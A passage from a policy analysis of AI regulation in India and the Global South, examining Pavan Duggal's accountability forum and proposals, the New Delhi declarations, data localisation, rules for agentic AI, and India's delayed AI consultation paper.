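If enforcement is the main problem, copying the EU Act will not solve it. The Act relies on providers to test and document their systems, on technical standards for doing so, and on authorities to check the results. Even the EU did not have the standards and authorities ready on time. Uribe Terán warns that developing countries risk being marginalised because they have less infrastructure, money and technical capacity. The split between the EU's risk-based model and America's market-led one makes their position harder. Some are adapting the European design anyway. Brazil's Senate, for instance, passed a risk-based AI bill in December 2024.

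Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, draws on ten years of audit work in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific. Magaard counts fewer than twenty published outside audits of working AI systems in that time, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms. Some models scored populations missing from their training data, and some remained biased after their developers had removed protected characteristics such as sex or race.

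These findings are better evidence for algorithmic colonialism than anything in Duggal's article, but Magaard sees the gap mainly as "a funding problem". Nobody is required or paid to audit these systems, and Magaard expects expertise to develop once there is money for it. Magaard wants the development banks and foundations that fund much of the important AI in these regions to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants, which they could do next year without a statute or a treaty. A new law would help if it required and funded audits, whether it was written in Brussels or New Delhi.

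### The International AI Accountability Forum

Duggal founded the IAAF at the India International Centre in New Delhi on 14 May 2026. Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum 2026 Set to Shape Global Discourse* (2026) lists three organisers: his law firm, the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub and the Global Artificial Intelligence Accountability Law and Governance Institute. Duggal leads all three. The programme was scheduled for 9 a.m. to 12.45 p.m.

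In that time the forum launched a charter, the New Delhi Compact and a 30-article declaration of rights, according to Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum Concluded Successfully with Landmark Global AI Governance Resolutions*. The charter provides for nine bodies, including a tribunal and a certification authority. It reserves 12 of the 21 seats on the governing council for member states from the Global South, and names Duggal as founder, founding chairman and "Chief Architect".

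The Compact has 42 paragraphs, with 12 principles and 13 obligations for states. The obligations include creating a national AI accountability authority and requiring impact assessments. Deadlines vary by tier to allow for developing countries' more limited institutions. This is a sensible answer to Uribe Terán's concern about capacity, although extra time helps only if a government uses it to hire and train people.

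The reversed burden of proof is the obligation that would matter most to the woman in Delhi. Normally a claimant has to show that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused the loss. The woman cannot see inside the scoring model, so she would probably fail. With the burden reversed, the company would have to show that its system was not to blame, and it has the records to do so. The EU has adopted a limited version. Its new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult. But the directive covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, not a refused loan.

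A follow-up meeting later in 2026 narrowed the idea to foreign companies. Digital Terminal's *Global South AI Law and Governance Dialogue 2026 Establishes Structured Legal Framework* (2026) lists a "Reverse Burden of Proof for Foreign AI Providers". This rule would not help a victim of an Indian company's model, and it might breach trade commitments to treat foreign services equally. The meeting also produced a more useful plan for an agreement under which developing countries would share information, recognise one another's audits and enforce rules together against companies abroad. The agreement would give Ghana some of the leverage it lacks alone. The organisers aimed to open it for signature within twelve months.

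None of this binds anyone yet. Digital Terminal calls the IAAF a "permanent multilateral institution", a term that usually means a body created by states. People from Ghana, Lebanon, the Netherlands and elsewhere attended, including the Italian MEP Brando Benifei and an official of India's law ministry, but the published accounts name no state that has joined. Until states join, there are no governments to fill the twelve reserved seats. The forum called on states to sign its declaration of rights and plans its first conference of parties for May 2027.

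Another statement of rights may also be unnecessary. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance, argues that international human rights law already provides the basis for action.

### The governments' New Delhi Declaration

Three documents with similar names came out of New Delhi within a year, and only one has governments behind it:

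| Document | Date | Who adopted or launched it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Accord | July 2025 | Participants in Duggal's summit | Recommendations |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Governments, the EU and a UN agency | Voluntary |
| New Delhi Compact | May 2026 | The IAAF | Proposed obligations; not a treaty in force |

The New Delhi Declaration, from the AI Impact Summit hosted by India's government, covers skills, energy use, security and access to AI (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It repeatedly calls its initiatives "voluntary" and creates no rights for people harmed by AI. Alongside it, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to improve testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South, which is closer to Duggal's concerns.

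Duggal cites the declaration as proof that India can bring countries together. He calls it the "New Delhi Declaration on Responsible Artificial Intelligence" and says 86 countries and two international organisations backed it. The name is wrong. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gives it as the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Duggal's total of 88 matches the number Nolan reported at the summit's close. The ministry's list has since grown to 92, with 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

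The declaration shows that India can gather signatures for a voluntary text, which is much easier than gathering them for binding duties. The United States, Russia and all 27 EU members endorsed it, so it is not a Global South document, although the publicity for Duggal's follow-up meeting counts it among those "adopted by the Global South". Nigeria, where Duggal's wronged citizen of Lagos lives, is not on the list of endorsers.

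## The law he wants India to pass, May to December 2026

On 20 May 2026, six days after founding the IAAF, Duggal called for India's Parliament to pass an AI law in an interview with the news agency ANI at CyberComm, an event held by the business chamber FICCI. Tribune's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate* (2026) carries the interview. He called the Information Technology Act "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and said much the same of the data protection act. He wants an AI statute that India designs for itself, a National AI Accountability Authority, rules that keep Indians' data in the country, and otherwise "minimal regulation". He named no foreign law in the interview, so any comparison of these proposals with the European, American or Chinese models is an inference.

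### A customised statute

Duggal said India should not blindly follow other countries' models and needs "its own customized approach". He had asked for the same thing in 2023. However, a single statute for the whole field is the European approach, not the American or Chinese one. Duggal did not say which parts of the EU AI Act would suit India badly, so his call for a customized approach gives Parliament little guidance on what to put in the law.

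He also said that India's decisions could become a benchmark for the Global South. Digital Terminal lists "authorship, not adoption" among the IAAF's four pillars, meaning that developing countries should write their own frameworks. Copying India's law would conflict with that principle, but adapting it to local needs, as Brazil's Senate did with the European design, would not.

### The National AI Accountability Authority

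The authority would make "all AI algorithms accountable to law" and give "effective remedies" to people whom AI harms. Its closest European equivalents are the national market surveillance authorities, whose enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). They can investigate a system and order its provider to correct or withdraw it. People can complain to them, but they do not award compensation, so victims have to seek it in court. Duggal did not specify whether "effective remedies" include compensation, but if they do, his authority would go further than the European ones.

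The American and Chinese models are less useful to Duggal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general pursue AI companies mostly under general consumer law. China's Cyberspace Administration is a powerful regulator, but it also polices political content, and Duggal's proposal includes nothing like that.

India has a modest precedent in its Information Technology Act, under which adjudicating officers can order compensation of up to 50 million rupees for certain computer-related wrongs, such as unauthorised access to someone's data. An AI authority with a similar power could spare the woman in Delhi a lawsuit over her refused loan.

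The EU Act imposes no new duties on most AI systems, so the authorities can concentrate on hiring, credit, policing and similar uses. An Indian authority responsible for all AI systems, including spam filters and film recommendations, would need either a very large staff or a rule that let it ignore most of them. Duggal did not propose such a rule in the interview, and he did not say who would appoint the authority's members or whether they could act against a ministry. The IAAF has asked states to set up authorities of this kind within 24 months of May 2026.

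### Data localisation

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. Duggal wants it for security as much as privacy. He does not want Indians' data to leave the country and then "be used against them", or against India's sovereignty. He also wants AI systems operating in India to remain subject to Indian law, a principle he calls Sovereign AI Accountability.

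This is the proposal closest to China's practice. China's data protection law requires critical infrastructure operators and companies that hold large amounts of personal data to store that data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. The EU's GDPR generally allows data to leave the EU if it remains adequately protected. The United States has no general localisation law, though since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries.

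India already has some of the powers Duggal wants. The Reserve Bank has required companies to store payment data in India since 2018, and the data protection act lets the government restrict transfers to countries it names. A new AI law could extend these controls to the text, images and voice recordings that people give to AI services. For example, a clinic in Jaipur may send medical data abroad each time it uses a foreign chatbot to summarise a patient's letter. The largest AI companies can afford to run their models on Indian servers, but a small foreign developer might leave instead, so the rule could strengthen the companies Duggal worries about.

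Storing data in India would keep it within regulators' reach if a foreign company ignored them. It would not by itself prevent misuse, because staff abroad can read data on an Indian server, and a company can train a model in Mumbai and then export it. To stop that, the law would also have to limit who can see the data and what they can do with it.

### Minimal regulation and his own frameworks

Duggal may have been partly reporting trade bodies' views in his remarks on minimal regulation. Speaking at a trade body's event, he began by describing what such bodies want, then said that "over-regulation is going to overkill". But he went on to recommend clear rules that everyone knows, followed by room for innovation, and he rejected leaving AI entirely to the market. This position appears closer to the current American federal preference than to the EU Act, although he wants a statute and Washington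 has not passed one.

His own frameworks would make for a demanding law. The New Delhi Compact already calls for impact assessments and a reversed burden of proof. Another of his proposals, the Duggal Agentic AI Black Box Recorder, would require tamper-proof logs of every step taken by any system at Level 3 or above on his five-level scale of autonomy, according to Digital Terminal. Companies would have to keep the logs for 24 to 84 months, and courts would accept them as primary evidence.

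The EU Act also requires logs, but only for high-risk systems, and companies must generally keep them for at least six months. Duggal's shortest period is two years, four times as long. If Level 3 includes an agent that approves refunds on its own, a small online shop in Pune would have to keep logs of each of the agent's decisions for at least that long. The logs would contain customers' messages and payment details, so a duty meant to protect people would also create a large store of personal data that thieves could steal.

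The reversed burden of proof also goes further than the EU's limited version. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026) notes that the EU relies on presumptions in the claimant's favour and a right to make the other side disclose evidence.

If a company had to keep complete logs and make that kind of disclosure, Duggal might not also need to reverse the burden of proof, because the victim or her expert could often work out what went wrong. A lighter law could require disclosure of the logs and reverse the burden only for a company that had failed to keep them.

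Most of this would be consistent if "minimal regulation" means few permissions and little paperwork before a product goes on sale, with strict responsibility once it has hurt someone. Digital Terminal's *Exclusive Chat with Dr. Pavan Duggal on Building Accountable AI Ecosystems* summarises a May 2026 interview at the IAAF in which he explained why regulation is not enough without strong accountability. His rule that accountability should rise with the autonomy people give to a system also supports this reading. That rule would attach many duties to an agent that moves money and almost none to a translation tool.

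His proposal to bar companies from defending themselves by arguing that "the algorithm did it" fits this reading very well. Such a rule costs a company nothing until somebody sues. Baker McKenzie reports that California recently enacted a similar law, which stops defendants from asserting that AI caused the harm.

The logs and impact assessments do not fit, because a company has to pay for them whether or not anything goes wrong. Autonomy is also a poor guide to danger. The model that scored the woman in Delhi only produced a number for a lender to act on, so it would probably rank low for autonomy, yet she lost a loan because of it. An agent that plays chess online all day without supervision is very autonomous but harmless. The EU Act's high-risk rules avoid this problem by classifying systems mainly by their purpose.

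### A law for AI agents

Duggal made his case more urgently on 10 September 2026, according to *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty* (Chundawat, 2026). He drew the foreign comparison himself, saying that no country had a law specifically on agentic AI and that Singapore had issued only voluntary guidelines. He said India could therefore set the standard for the Global South.

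He is right about Singapore. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement of 22 January, offers "guidance to organisations". It advises companies to limit an agent's powers and its access to tools and data, decide when a human must approve an action, test the agent throughout its life, and teach people to use it responsibly. Chan confirms in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that compliance is voluntary. Organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, and anyone they harm can still rely on ordinary law.

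Singapore had also updated its guidance on AI agents by the time Duggal spoke. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a revision of 20 May with case studies and advice on multi-agent systems. In the same month, the regulator published a discussion paper on who should be legally responsible when an agent causes harm. Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* reports that more than 20 members of the legal community advised on it. Liability is the subject Duggal most wants India to lead on.

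His claim about the rest of the world is accurate only if he means a statute written specifically for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents but that its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The ban on harmful manipulation already applies to an agent, as do the transparency rules if it deals with people or generates content. From December 2027, an agent that screens job applicants will have to meet the high-risk requirements. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can also help bring it under the stricter rules for systemic risk.

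India could learn from weaknesses in Europe's coverage of AI agents. The Commission calls its own thinking on agents preliminary. Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* treats their classification under the Act as an open legal problem and calls for more oversight of the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents as they work across different systems. If a travel company's agent asks a bank's agent to make a payment and the money goes to the wrong account, each company's system may be sound, and the mistake may lie in the instruction that passed between them.

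To remedy this, Srinivasan (2026), in a piece for Berkeley's technology law journal, proposes requiring a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted and what instructions it received. This supports Duggal's idea of compulsory logs, but the duty is narrower. Srinivasan adds that a victim cannot use these records to find the responsible developer unless each agent has a reliable identity. An Indian law on agents would have to provide for reliable identities too.

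Existing Indian law generally holds an AI agent's developer or operator liable for its actions, because India does not recognise agents as legal persons, as the lawyer Probir Roy Chowdhury explains in JSA's *Legal Checkpoints for AI Agents Now Mission Critical, Say Experts* (2026). Companies rely on contracts and tort law to manage the rest. This works badly for people who have no contract with the company, though it is tolerable between businesses that negotiated one.

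Duggal wants the law passed quickly because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. He said it might arrive "by the end of this year or early next year", with superintelligence possibly a few years later, and called the next two to three years crucial. If he is right about AGI, an Indian statute will come too late. India's data protection act took five years from its first official draft in 2018 to its passage in 2023, and its main duties have not yet taken effect. His forecast would justify emergency government rules more than it would a long new act.

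The case for a law on agents does not depend on the forecast, because agents already make payments and change company records. In a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders, 48% said they were deploying or adopting agents, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

### The government's delayed paper

By the time of Duggal's September statement, the IT minister and the ministry's top civil servant had both said that India might need a separate AI law. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that the paper would focus on safety and deepfakes. Vaishnaw said legislation alone could not govern AI, called for a "techno-legal solution", and expected industry to take primary responsibility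 for dealing with the risks. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and that the ministry blamed developments in advanced models. The government had not yet begun the consultation or published a bill. Tsaaro's *Decoding the AI (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025* discusses an earlier bill, but it is a private member's bill, and India's Parliament has not passed one of those since 1970. Duggal seems to have made no widely reported comment on the October plan.

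Vaishnaw's plan would give Duggal the statute he asked for, but perhaps not the provisions he wanted. A law built around deepfakes would do little for people denied a loan or a job by software. Consultation may also soften the text. According to Tsaaro, the government's January 2025 draft of the AI guidelines was fairly cautious about risk, but the final version, after extensive consultation, put more weight on enabling the technology.

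Financial regulators are moving faster. IAPP reported that on 24 June the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI that lenders and credit bureaus buy from other companies. If the bank finalises it, borrowers could get better-tested scoring models before Parliament sees an AI bill. The Reserve Bank also already knows the lenders it supervises, while a new authority for all algorithms would not. But the bank's rules cannot cover AI that employers use to screen job applicants.

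### Industry and Pattanaik

Sandip Patel, who runs IBM in India and South Asia, thinks the present arrangement works. In IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026), he praises India for regulating only to the point where it does not stifle innovation or investment, and expects this balance to continue for a while. He also says companies should know where their data comes from and be able to explain their systems' results, which is close to Duggal's principle of transparency. He and Duggal disagree over whether the law should compel companies to do so. Patel has a commercial interest, because IBM sells AI governance software and he promoted it in the interview. But a strict law might increase sales of that software, which makes his preference for light rules somewhat more persuasive.

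Pattanaik argues for a law with an example in which no foreign company is to blame. A widow in Hyderabad lost her subsidised rice because a computer system run by the state of Telangana confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The system cut off thousands of families, and officials left them to prove they were poor enough for the food. No law required anyone to explain or review the decision.

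Duggal's objection to blind copying does not rule out Pattanaik's plan to adapt the EU's risk-based design and build on India's public digital systems. But Duggal and Pattanaik would sort AI systems differently. Telangana's software matched records and had little autonomy, so it might have light duties under Duggal's scale. The EU Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits as high-risk, so an Indian law modelled on it would have covered the widow's case.

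The Telangana case also shows why the independence of the authority Duggal proposes matters. His phrase "all AI algorithms" includes the government's own, but India's data protection act lets the government exempt state bodies it chooses, and an AI law could contain the same clause. Pattanaik points to another risk in relying on ministries. In March 2024 the IT ministry told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after industry protested. An act of Parliament would be harder to reverse, but any mistakes in it would also take longer to correct.
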